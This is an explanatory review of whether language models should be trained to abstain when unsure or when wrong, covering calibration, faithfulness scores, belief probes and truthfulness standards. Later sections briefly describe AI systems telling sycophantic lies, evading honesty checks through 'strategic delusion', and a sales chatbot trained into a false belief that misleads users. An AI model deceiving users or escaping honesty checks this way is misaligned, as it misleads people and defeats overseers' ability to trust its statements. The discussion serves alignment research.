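# Honesty versus accuracy as the target when language models are trained to say "I don't know"

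## Two rules for declining and where they disagree

A large language model will answer almost any factual question, and its false answers, which researchers call hallucinations, read as fluently as its true ones. One way to reduce hallucinations is abstention, in which developers fine-tune the model (train it further on a fairly small set of examples) to decline some questions, usually by saying "I don't know". Developers then have to choose whether the model should decline when its confidence in its answer is low or when its answer is wrong. These two rules often give the same result, but a pair of examples shows that they can differ.

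In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, what gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off. They wrote the prompt in the voice of a child with a school project. The model answered hydrogen gas with a probability of 0.98, but the reference answer is hydrogen chloride. The example shows that a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. It is not a clean case of a settled false belief, because the researchers were looking for errors of this kind and the same model had reliably given the right answer under a plainer prompt.

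For the other question, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Suppose a fourth attempt had given the right date. Any single guess has only about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but a model that guesses the birthdays of thousands of people will get some right. The fourth answer would be correct, but the model would have had no better grounds for it than for the first three.

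If the model should decline when it is unsure, it should have declined the birthday question and answered the chemistry question. If it should decline when its answer would be wrong, it should have done the opposite.

Without training to decline, models tend to answer both. Kalai and colleagues attribute this largely to grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score and never lowers it.

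### Belief, honesty and confidence

This section uses a working definition of belief, since it is disputed whether language models believe anything in the human sense. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions are consistent with that answer. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France will name Paris when asked for the capital, and will also give directions to Paris when someone wants to drive to the French capital. By this definition, a model has no belief on a matter if its answers change when the question is repeated, as DeepSeek-V3's do when it is asked for Kalai's birthday.

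Honesty is agreement between what a model says and what it believes. Accuracy is agreement between what it says or believes and the facts. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, write the distinction as three conditions, each of which has to hold for every statement $S$:

$$\text{Honest: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)$$
$$\text{Undeluded: } \text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$$
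$$\text{Truthful: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$$

A model that is honest and undeluded must also be truthful, because it says only what it believes and believes only what is true. Honesty alone doesn't guarantee accuracy. If a gas is hydrogen chloride, a model that believes it is hydrogen, and says so, is honest but inaccurate. A model that believes it is hydrogen chloride but says hydrogen to please a user is dishonest, even though its belief is accurate. A model that states nothing counts as honest and truthful whatever it believes, so anyone who measures abstention also has to report coverage, the share of questions the model answers.

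The field uses "honesty" more loosely than this. In *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found definitions that include accuracy, calibration and explainability. Their own definition requires a model to recognise what it knows and does not know, and to express its knowledge faithfully. A definition that broad counts both rules for declining as training for honesty and hides the disagreement between them, which the narrow sense keeps visible.

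Intrinsic confidence is how strongly a model favours its answer. Researchers estimate it from the probabilities of the answer's tokens (the word pieces that a model produces one at a time), from repeated sampling, or from the network's internal activations. If nine out of ten samples give the same answer, the confidence by sampling is 0.9. The confidence a model states when asked is different, because it is another output and may not match the internal state. The choice of measure can greatly change how many errors count as high-confidence. In *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), high-confidence errors made up 21% of one 7-billion-parameter model's errors on trivia questions by token probability and 78% by stated confidence.

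Confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways. It is calibrated if answers given with confidence $p$ are right a fraction $p$ of the time:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

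A well-calibrated model can still be poor at discrimination, meaning that its confidence does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In the simplest example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026), a model reports 0.6 confidence on every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out errors because it is the same for every answer. Yona and colleagues also simulate a more realistic model with good calibration, an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its errors down to 5% by declining low-confidence questions, this model has to withhold 52% of its right answers. The loss becomes negligible only at an AUROC of about 0.95, which Yona and colleagues judged in May 2026 to be far above that of any method reported for questions that demand a lot of knowledge.

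Newer models may be closer to that level on easy questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.956 for the stated confidence of DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for that of Claude Sonnet 5. Using agreement with three further samples as the confidence measure gave much lower AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. These figures are imprecise because each model answered only 99 trivia questions and got eight or nine wrong. They are also weak evidence about the rare facts on which models hallucinate most.

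### The shared recipe

Both rules fit into the same training procedure. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, set the pattern, and Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, ran the two rules side by side in a version with four steps:

1. Put each training question to the model before any fine-tuning, and record its answer. Asaria and colleagues used short factual questions and took the most probable token at each step.
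2. Label each question "answer" or "I don't know".
3. Write a target response for each question. Where the label is "answer", the target is the model's own recorded answer. Where it is "I don't know", the target is a fixed sentence such as "I'm not sure."
4. Fine-tune the model on these pairs, which raises the probability of the target responses.

The two rules differ only in the labelling step, but training methods also vary in other ways. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, mainly kept the reference answer in every training example and added "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it, so their models learned to flag an answer more than to withhold it.

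The belief-based target uses nothing but the model's confidence. If the recorded answer $a(q)$ to question $q$ consists of the tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_m$, its score is the mean log-probability that the model gave them:

$$s(q) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(t_i \mid q, t_{<i})$$

$$\text{Belief-based: label } q \text{ "I don't know" if } s(q) < c$$

A two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has a score of about −0.16, while one with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 has a score of about −1.41. A cutoff $c$ of −0.7, which corresponds to a typical token probability of one half, keeps the first answer and replaces the second with "I don't know". Asaria and colleagues set the cutoff by ranking all the questions and taking the lowest-scoring fraction, so the developer decides in advance how many training questions are labeled "I don't know".

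Entropy could also serve as the score, instead of token probability. In a variant of their method, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and computed the entropy, $u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, where $p_j$ is the share of samples that gave answer $j$. Ten identical answers give an entropy of zero. The three different birthdays give $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, the maximum for three samples. Zhang and colleagues then labelled the half of the questions with the highest entropy as unsure.

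The correctness-based target ignores confidence and compares the recorded answer with a reference answer $a^*(q)$:

$$\text{Correctness-based: label } q \text{ "I don't know" if } a(q) \neq a^*(q)$$

The correctness-based rule doesn't require choosing a cutoff. A model that gets 70% of the training questions wrong receives the "I don't know" label on 70% of them. The rule does need an answer key, and keys contain mistakes. When Meyer and colleagues checked the 14 answers that automatic matching had marked wrong for DeepSeek Flash, four were right and one question was open to dispute. Labels based on that key would have taught the model to decline questions it had answered correctly.

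A softer version of this rule samples several answers to a question and measures the model's expected accuracy as the share that are correct. Li and colleagues describe a benchmark that treats a question as known only if this share passes a threshold. One lucky answer usually wouldn't be enough to pass, so part of the conflict between the rules comes from labelling a question based on a single answer.

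### Four cases

Crossing confidence with correctness gives four kinds of question:

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model is confident | Both targets: answer | Belief-based: answer. Correctness-based: "I don't know" |
| The model is unsure | Belief-based: "I don't know". Correctness-based: answer | Both targets: "I don't know" |

The targets agree on confident right answers and on unsure wrong ones. They conflict on confident misconceptions, like the hydrogen answer, and on lucky guesses, like the imagined correct guess of the birthday. When the model is confident in a misconception, the belief-based recipe uses the model's own answer as the target response, so fine-tuning trains the model to repeat the falsehood, as Asaria and colleagues acknowledge. The correctness-based recipe rewards the model for guessing when the guess happens to be right.

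If discrimination were perfect, with every right answer above the cutoff and every wrong one below it, the two rules would never conflict. Good calibration does not guarantee this. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 500 questions with confidence 0.9 and another 500 with confidence 0.3, and the cutoff is 0.5. It will have 50 confident errors and 150 unsure right answers, so the rules conflict on a fifth of the questions. Current models still make errors that resampling does not reveal. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, all three extra samples repeated the original mistake in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

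There are three main positions on this. The belief-based position is that a model's words should match its internal state, and that confident errors are what Yona and colleagues call "honest mistakes", to be fixed by improving the model's knowledge. Yona and colleagues would rather have the model hedge than decline. The correctness-based position is that a false answer does harm even if the model believes it, so the label should depend on the facts. The third position is to correct the model's confidence first, until it tracks the chance of being right, and then have the model decline below a threshold. The scoring rule in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) works this way, since answering improves the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds a stated level.

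The choice matters beyond trivia because honesty is one of the standard goals of alignment. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, defines alignment as making AI meet intended behaviour, goals and values. Developers use labels to turn such goals into training data. "I don't know" is a statement about the model's own knowledge, so if a model firmly but wrongly believes that the gas is hydrogen, the correctness-based label trains it to misreport what it believes. This spares the user a false claim about chemistry but gives them a false claim about the model. The belief-based label trains the model to answer "hydrogen", which is honest but misinforms the user.

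It is not obvious which of these is worse. Yona and colleagues stress that people who oversee an AI system need to know when it is unsure so that they can check its work, which favours keeping "I don't know" as a faithful report. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as the standard, partly because outsiders can check a statement against the world more easily than against a belief, and partly because a system under pressure to say something false could pass an honesty test by coming to believe it. It seems clear that developers cannot assume that achieving one goal will achieve the other. Ren and colleagues compared 27 models and found that accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60).

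It is also unclear whether a model can follow a correctness-based label at all. After fine-tuning, it has no answer key for new questions and can rely only on its internal state. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict correctness from a model's activations, reached an AUROC of only 0.59. Once the researchers controlled for confidence, the probe's scores did not help predict when the model would decline. If this holds more widely, a model trained on correctness may decline based on much the same signal as a model trained on doubt.

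## The case for declining when the model doubts its answer

If a fine-tuned model can rely only on its internal state, it makes some sense to use that state as the training target. Yona and colleagues give the fullest recent statement of this belief-based position. They think developers should use the word "hallucination" only for confident errors, meaning false information that a model gives without suitable qualification. If the model marks a wrong answer as a guess, they treat it as a hypothesis for the user to check. They propose aiming for faithful uncertainty, which means that the uncertainty a model expresses should match its internal uncertainty.

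They measure the model's own doubt, or intrinsic uncertainty, by repeated sampling. If model $M$ gives answer $A$, they put the question to it $k$ more times and count how many of the new answers contradict $A$:

$$\text{conf}_M(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[A \text{ contradicts } A_i]$$

For the expressed doubt, another language model reads the response and estimates how likely a reader would think $A$ to be true, going only by the wording. This estimate is the answer's decisiveness, $\text{dec}(A)$. For a response that makes a single claim,

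$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - |\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}_M(A)|$$

and a longer response gets the average over its claims.

Suppose a model gives someone's birthday as 3 July, and eight of ten further samples give other dates. Its intrinsic confidence in that date is therefore 0.2. If it states the date flatly, with a decisiveness of 0.95, its faithfulness is 0.25. If it writes that it isn't sure but the date might be 3 July, and this reads as a probability of 0.3, its faithfulness is 0.9. The calculation doesn't use the person's real birthday.

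This is the core of what Yona and colleagues call the feasibility argument. To avoid all errors, a model's output has to match the world, but a finite set of parameters cannot hold every fact. To be faithful, the output only has to match a quantity that the model's own parameters determine. If an answer has a probability of 0.6, the model only has to detect that probability and express it as a suitable hedge, whether or not the answer is true. Because the model produces both the probability and the hedge, Yona and colleagues think that better training or architecture could in principle solve this task.

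A model's weights determine its confidence in an answer, but that does not guarantee that the model can report it. Estimating confidence by sampling ten answers takes ten extra runs, while the model has to choose its words in one. Without special training, models report their confidence badly. Yona and colleagues score how faithfully a model's wording reflects its confidence, averaged over all confidence levels. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, where 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to confidence.

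Training seems to make models much better at expressing their uncertainty faithfully. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, including Yona, had small models attach a confidence score to each sentence they wrote. The training process sampled several responses to the same question, estimated the model's intrinsic confidence from how much they agreed, and rewarded confidence scores close to that estimate. It also asked the model to predict how faithful its confidence scores were, and increased the reward for faithful responses when the prediction was accurate. After training on 2,000 trivia questions, Llama-3.1-8B's average on a revised version of the faithfulness score rose from 0.60 to 0.84 over ten datasets, and that of Alibaba's similar-sized Qwen3-8B rose from 0.54 to 0.83. GPT-5 and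 Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got only a prompt designed to improve their hedging, scored 0.61 and 0.70.

These results support the feasibility argument, but they don't show that a developer can train a model this way without knowing the correct answers. The reward also depended on whether the answer was correct and how well confidence matched accuracy, because earlier methods that aimed at faithfulness tended to worsen both. Liu and colleagues regard some conflict between faithful and accurate confidence as inherent, since a model that is sure of a falsehood should give a high score to be faithful but a low one to be accurate. They leave the choice to whoever deploys the model.

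The scores also provide little information about declining. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) explains that the standard calculation leaves out every question the model declines. A model could therefore refuse questions without lowering its faithfulness score, even if it would have answered them the same way ten times out of ten.

### The cost of avoiding errors

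Faithfulness is a weaker goal than accuracy. The argument for settling for it depends on how much correct information a model must withhold to avoid giving false information.

Yona and colleagues got their figure of 52%, for a model with an AUROC of 0.71, by simulating 25,000 answers. They drew confidence scores for right answers from a distribution that leans towards high values, and scores for wrong answers from one that leans towards low values. The two distributions overlapped heavily. They then adjusted the scores until calibration was nearly perfect, so that poor calibration could not explain the result. Finally, they raised the cutoff for answering in steps and counted the right and wrong answers that remained.

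On 10,000 questions, the simulated model would start with 7,500 right answers and 2,500 wrong ones. To reduce the wrong answers to the target of 5%, or 500, it would have to withhold about 3,900 right ones. It would then answer only about 4,100 questions and get roughly one in eight of them wrong, because the 5% target is a share of all questions, not just those it answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of its right answers to meet the same target.

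The published AUROCs that Yona and colleagues collected for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies, which they consider close to the rare facts that interest them. They also cite Joglekar and colleagues (2025), who trained models to confess to violating safety rules and found that this did not carry over to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent internally.

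The 52% figure is best read as an illustration, because it depends on the shape of the two distributions and many of the AUROCs come from older models. Meyer and colleagues' results suggest that newer models are much better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, at least on easy trivia. If models reached an AUROC of 0.95 on rare facts too, the loss would fall below 5% and most of the argument based on that loss would disappear, but this would not affect the feasibility argument.

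### Hedged answers and honest mistakes

Yona and colleagues prefer hedging to refusal mainly because refusal also withholds right answers. Suppose a calibrated model is 60% confident in each of its answers to 100 questions. If it declines them all, it spares the user 40 wrong answers but withholds 60 right ones. If it answers and conveys that it is about 60% sure, the user gets the 60 right answers along with a warning that any answer could be wrong. They compare this with a doctor, whom patients trust for separating a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis rather than for knowing everything. This works only if the hedges vary with the model's confidence.

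The claim that a model's words should match its internal states only partly supports the belief-based recipe. It supports using the model's own doubt as the signal, but not "I don't know" as the response, because a fixed refusal is a very coarse hedge that also withholds the answer. Refusal may still be better where users are likely to ignore a hedge or where acting on a wrong guess would be dangerous, and a developer may prefer it just because it is simple and predictable. But this is a case for refusing under certain conditions, and it needs more support than the claim about internal states provides.

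No change in wording could remove confident errors, or "honest mistakes", without making the model misreport its own confidence, so Yona and colleagues look to better knowledge for the remedy. They still count a confident error as a hallucination, although a faithful one. Accepting these errors is probably the most serious concession in the belief-based position, because users will keep getting false answers until someone improves the model's knowledge.

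### Labels that need no answer key

The belief-based target also has practical advantages. It needs no reference answers, so a developer can train on any question, even one without an answer key, and errors in a key can't corrupt the labels. Tjandra and colleagues (2024), for example, based their labels on how much a model's sampled answers differed in meaning.

Labels can also go out of date. Yona and colleagues describe what they call the bootstrapping paradox. A fine-tuning dataset is fixed, but the correct label for a question depends on what the model knows at the time. If a model has since learned a fact that the dataset still labels "I don't know", training on that label teaches it to express doubt it does not have. In the opposite case, training teaches it to fake confidence. With a belief-based target, developers can rerun the questions through the current model to relabel them automatically.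 They could do the same with a correctness-based target if they have the answer key, so the advantage of the belief-based target is mostly that it costs less and covers more questions. Even new labels describe the model before fine-tuning, which then changes it. Reinforcement learning of the kind Liu and colleagues used reduces this problem because it estimates confidence from the model as it trains.

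Another reason concerns models that can search the web or use other tools. Yona and colleagues argue that these models still need to gauge their own uncertainty, even though they can look things up. A model has to decide when to search and how far to trust a page that contradicts its own answer. It has no answer key for these decisions, and its doubt is one of the few signals it can use.

These advantages depend on an informative confidence signal, and Yona and colleagues list ways it can fail. A model might learn to sound doubtful without being uncertain, for instance by hedging whenever a rare name appears in the question. Later stages of training also tend to make models more confident than they were after pretraining. Suppose a model gives four different answers across ten samples before this training and the same answer in all ten afterwards. It has learned nothing new about the question,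 but the belief-based label changes from "I don't know" to "answer".

### Labels from inside the network

Developers can also look for doubt in the model's activations. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, did this because they consider correctness-based labels noisy: a lucky guess counts as knowledge, and a right answer in the wrong format counts as ignorance. Their method, GeoDe, works as follows:

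1. Put 10,000 trivia questions to the model and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Train a probe on the network's activations $\mathbf{x}$ to predict which questions the model gets right. The probe is a linear classifier with weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$.
3. For each remaining training question, calculate its distance from the probe's decision boundary, $d = (\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x} + b)/\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert$. If $d$ is positive, the probe predicts a right answer.
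4. Discard the three quarters of the questions that lie closest to the boundary, on either side of it.
5. Fine-tune the model on the rest, with the reference answer as the target where $d$ is positive and "I don't know" where it is negative.

The "gray zone" of the title is the region around the boundary, where questions the model can answer are mixed with ones it can't. Among the 10% of questions closest to the boundary, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, which is not much better than chance.

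An and colleagues compared GeoDe with R-Tuning, which labels questions by correctness, and with Probe-Tuning, which takes its labels from a probe but keeps all the questions. Their reliability score combines how well the fine-tuned model preserves the original model's correct answers with how well it declines the questions the original got wrong. The table gives the scores, out of 100, for probes that read the activations just before the model starts to answer. Training used only TriviaQA, so the other three datasets test whether the behaviour carries over.

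| Model and dataset | R-Tuning | Probe-Tuning | GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | 74.4 | 75.7 | 77.1 |
| Llama3-8B, Natural Questions | 58.7 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| Llama3-8B, SciQ | 63.5 | 64.5 | 68.3 |
| Llama3-8B, SimpleQA | 25.4 | 22.6 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 75.0 | 73.3 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 58.7 | 59.4 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, SciQ | 59.3 | 58.5 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

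GeoDe has the highest score in every row, though some margins are small. The Probe-Tuning column is more informative about the choice of target. Replacing correctness labels with probe labels, without filtering, helped in four rows, hurt in three and made no difference in one. Most of GeoDe's consistent advantage therefore seems to come from dropping the ambiguous questions. When An and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the quarter of questions closest to the boundary, its TriviaQA score fell from 77.6 to 73.2. Filtering also helps correctness-based labels. A stricter version of R-Tuning, which keeps a question only if ten sampled answers are all right or all wrong, reached 76.2 on the same test.

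An and colleagues present the method as a way to build training data from the model's internal beliefs, but it also depends on knowing which answers are correct. They train the probe on answers they have already marked right or wrong, and the fine-tuning targets include reference answers. For the reliability score, a known question is one that the original model answered correctly, so lucky guesses count as knowledge.

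In a test where the model received documents containing the answer, a version of GeoDe that reads the activations after the model's answer cut wrong answers from 28.8% to 9.2% of the total, but also cut right answers from 71.2% to 55.8%. All the models in the experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### What counts as a belief

A belief-based label assumes that the model has something like a belief. Agreement between samples is weak evidence of this, since it covers only one wording of one question. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a broader test. They reasoned that if a model has a degree of belief about something, a single number should predict how it responds to many different prompts about it.

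They used three tasks: deciding whether a patient needs a test for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. In each task they took 500 cases and asked for 16 outputs per case, including stated probabilities, plain decisions, and decisions at given betting odds. They then fitted a statistical model in which one hidden number $z$, between 0 and 1, drives all the outputs. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, the model is

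$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely, and each prompt can change only the threshold and how sharply the decision depends on it.

Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from some of a model's outputs and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. In the best models, a single stated probability provided more than 90% of this predictive power. Weaker models were much less coherent. For example, many needed a higher degree of belief before they would act if the prompt framed the decision as a bet.

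This supports the belief-based position, since it suggests that capable models have a fairly stable quantity for their words to match, and that developers can often learn it by asking. But the tasks called for judgement about uncertain cases, and recalling an obscure fact may work differently. The inferred belief also changed as the models reasoned. In the two models that Smolin and Wilder examined for this, about half the variation in stated probabilities for a single case depended on which line of reasoning the model followed. A label based on a quick answer may therefore not fit the same model after longer reasoning. Smolin and Wilder also accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

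A model can also be confident in an answer that it would change under a different prompt. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a probe to sort statements into those a model believes, those it disbelieves and those on which it suspends belief. It then checks whether each belief persists when the prompt supposes another statement that the model does not disbelieve. The probability of a belief predicted a meaningful part of its stability but far from all of it. In the hydrochloric acid question, a labelling rule based only on confidence would treat "hydrogen" as a firm belief, although a plainer prompt was enough to bring out the right answer.

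### The critique of belief probes

There are strong reasons to doubt that probes offer a more direct way to read a model's beliefs. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on the activations of LLaMA-30B to separate true statements from false ones. The probes classified scientific statements with 81% to 83% accuracy. When they negated the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and a set of negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

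They concluded that the probes had probably learned a property that correlates with truth in the training data, rather than truth itself, perhaps "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed". More varied data can rule out the first, but the second is harder to remove because researchers need to train probes on statements whose truth nobody disputes, and most such statements are also commonly believed.

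A method by Burns and colleagues (2022) avoids truth labels by looking for a pattern in the activations that is logically consistent: the probabilities it assigns to a statement and to its negation should add up to one. In Levinstein and Herrmann's reconstruction its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, about the level of chance. They argue that consistency can't single out truth, because many other properties satisfy it. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$, such as being commonly believed,

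$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1$$

A probe that had learned "true and commonly believed" would therefore pass this test as easily as one that had learned "true".

Even an accurate probe might not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices from an uncle's tips. The uncle is always wrong, so the forecaster reverses each tip. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, and he does not act on them. A probe could use a model in the same way, because it is trained to predict accurately, whatever the model itself does with the information. GeoDe's probe, for example, might predict errors from the presence of rare names even if the model doesn't use their rarity when it answers. The probe would then be useful for detecting errors, but its output would not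 be the model's belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, turned these objections into four standards for a belief-like representation. It should be reasonably accurate on matters where the model ought to know the truth. It should be coherent, so that rewording a statement doesn't change the belief, and beliefs about logical combinations of statements are consistent with beliefs about their parts. It should work the same way across subjects. And the model should use it in producing its output, a condition that isn't met in the case of the uncle. A representation can meet each standard to varying degrees. Both papers treat whether models have beliefs as an open empirical question.

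The critique is weaker against token probabilities and repeated sampling, because these measure what the model itself tends to output, but they also establish less. A developer can train a model to say "I'm not sure" without settling whether models have beliefs if the phrase only has to mean "I might answer differently if you asked again", which is close to how Yona and colleagues use it. The level of agreement between samples is not enough to show that the model has weighed the matter and found its grounds weak.

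### Could better probes find the truth?

Yona and colleagues consider the objection that a network may represent the truth internally even when its output is false, and that researchers don't yet have good enough tools to extract it. If so, poor discrimination is a temporary problem, and developers should keep aiming for accuracy. They reply that looking for such tools is worthwhile but relies on the strong assumption that the network has a universal representation of truth, covering even the rarest facts. They doubt this because probes have generalised so poorly. Confidence signals, by contrast, already exist and have plenty of room for improvement.

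Some newer evidence favours the objection. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on one kind of statement usually worked on the others, but it failed on sycophantic lies (AUROC about 0.55), in which the model gives up its original answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together, including sycophantic lies, did well on each of them. So the activations do contain a general direction for truth, despite the failure of narrowly trained probes.

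How the model uses this direction is less clear. Ying and colleagues pushed a smaller Llama model's activations along various truth directions while it compared right and wrong answers to hard factual questions. Most domain-specific directions slightly strengthened its preference for the right answer, but the general direction slightly weakened it. The general direction is therefore a poor candidate for a belief by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. The effects were also minimal on questions where the model initially favoured the wrong answer, which is where a hidden truth would be most valuable.

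*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also found that probes trained on simple factual recall carried over to similar recall tasks but did much worse on most tasks that required counting facts. In at least one of those counting tasks, a probe trained for that task could still read the truth from the activations, so the information was present but in a different form.

Yona and colleagues' reply still looks reasonable for rare facts, since these experiments contain little evidence that a network encodes the right answer when it has barely seen the fact in training. The question is more open for better-known facts. If a probe found the right answer inside a model that was giving a wrong one, and the model used that information elsewhere, it would no longer be obvious that the model believed its wrong answer. The belief-based rule would then also count against giving it. If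 nothing in the network favours the right answer, a better probe won't find it, and the error remains what Yona and colleagues call an honest mistake.

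## The case for declining when the answer is wrong

An honest mistake can do as much damage as an invented answer, since a reader usually can't tell them apart and may act on either. Evans and colleagues describe two ways a false statement does harm. A reader who believes it ends up with less accurate beliefs and may make worse decisions. If an insurer's AI system wrongly tells a patient that the policy excludes an expensive but effective treatment, the patient may go without it, and is no better off if the system was sure of its answer. A reader who doesn't believe a false statement is also harmed, because someone who can't tell a system's true statements from its false ones has to distrust both.

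Hedging, which Yona and colleagues prefer to refusal, does not warn readers when an answer is confident but wrong. The correctness-based label is meant to stop the model from giving such answers.

### A standard that outsiders can check

Evans and colleagues chose truthfulness over honesty as the main standard that society should hold AI systems to, and they addressed training only indirectly. They expect a fully truthful system to be honest in almost all cases, whereas an honest system may be badly mistaken.

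One argument for targeting truthfulness is that it is easier to verify than honesty. An evaluator can check truthfulness just by comparing a statement with the world, but checking honesty requires knowing what the system believes, and it may be unclear whether it believes anything. A developer who wanted a system that could lie could make it so hard to interpret that nobody could show a gap between its beliefs and its statements. Training could have the same effect unintentionally if a system earned more reward by escaping the honesty check.

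It can also be unclear whose beliefs determine whether a statement is honest. Evans and colleagues imagine a company spokesperson who sincerely says something that other staff know to be false. The company has arguably lied, although the spokesperson has not. A network of AI systems could also produce falsehoods without any single part contradicting its own beliefs. Under a truthfulness standard, the company that built the network would still be responsible for those falsehoods.

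Their third reason is "strategic delusion." If training rewards a system both for honesty and for making a false statement, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the statement. A developer could also instill such a belief deliberately and deploy the system where it misleads users most.

Belief-based labels have this problem. Suppose a hat company trains a chatbot to maximise sales, and the chatbot becomes 99% confident that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one part of it. The belief-based label for a question about the hats' ultraviolet protection would be "answer", and the chatbot would pass an honesty test, although a laboratory measurement would expose the error. Such a false belief can arise unintentionally, because later stages of training can raise a model's confidence without teaching it anything new.

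Evans and colleagues conclude that enforcing honesty alone would not be enough, but they still see value in it. They think a completely honest system may be possible, whereas any system that makes many statements will sometimes be wrong. They expect researchers who want truthful AI to benefit from understanding and rewarding honesty, and they think certifying systems as honest could be an important part of a broader standard. If evaluators could show that a mostly truthful system always says what it believes, that would be good evidence that its few falsehoods were not optimised to do harm.

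### Negligent falsehoods

The standard that Evans and colleagues propose is more lenient than the correctness-based label. They would penalise only negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that AI systems of the time could have recognised as such. In one version, human or AI evaluators give a statement $S$ an accuracy score between 0 and 1, using everything known about the matter, including evidence that came to light later. A set of benchmark AI systems, with limited resources, scores it too. With a threshold $\theta$,

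$$\text{negligent}(S) \iff a_{\text{evaluators}}(S) < \theta \ \text{ and } \ a_{\text{benchmark}}(S) < \theta$$

How capable the particular system was doesn't matter. If it did, a developer could avoid blame by deploying a weak system.

By this standard, the answer "hydrogen" would be negligent if comparable models could easily tell that it was wrong, but an error that every contemporary system would make might not be negligent. A correctness-based label would be "I don't know" in both cases.

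Their advice on meeting the standard also sounds rather belief-based. They expect a system to be aware of what it does and doesn't know, and to decline or note its uncertainty when unsure, but not to know every answer. So their argument supports judging finished models by the truth of their statements more clearly than labelling each training question by correctness. A developer could train a model on its own confidence and still let outsiders judge it on accuracy.

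Refusals are harder to check than answers. An outsider can look up which gas hydrochloric acid gives off, but Evans and colleagues count "I don't know" as a self-regarding statement, one that a system makes about itself. Without reliable tools for reading a system's internal state, evaluators can test whether it was unsure only through indirect evidence, such as whether its other behaviour fits the statement.

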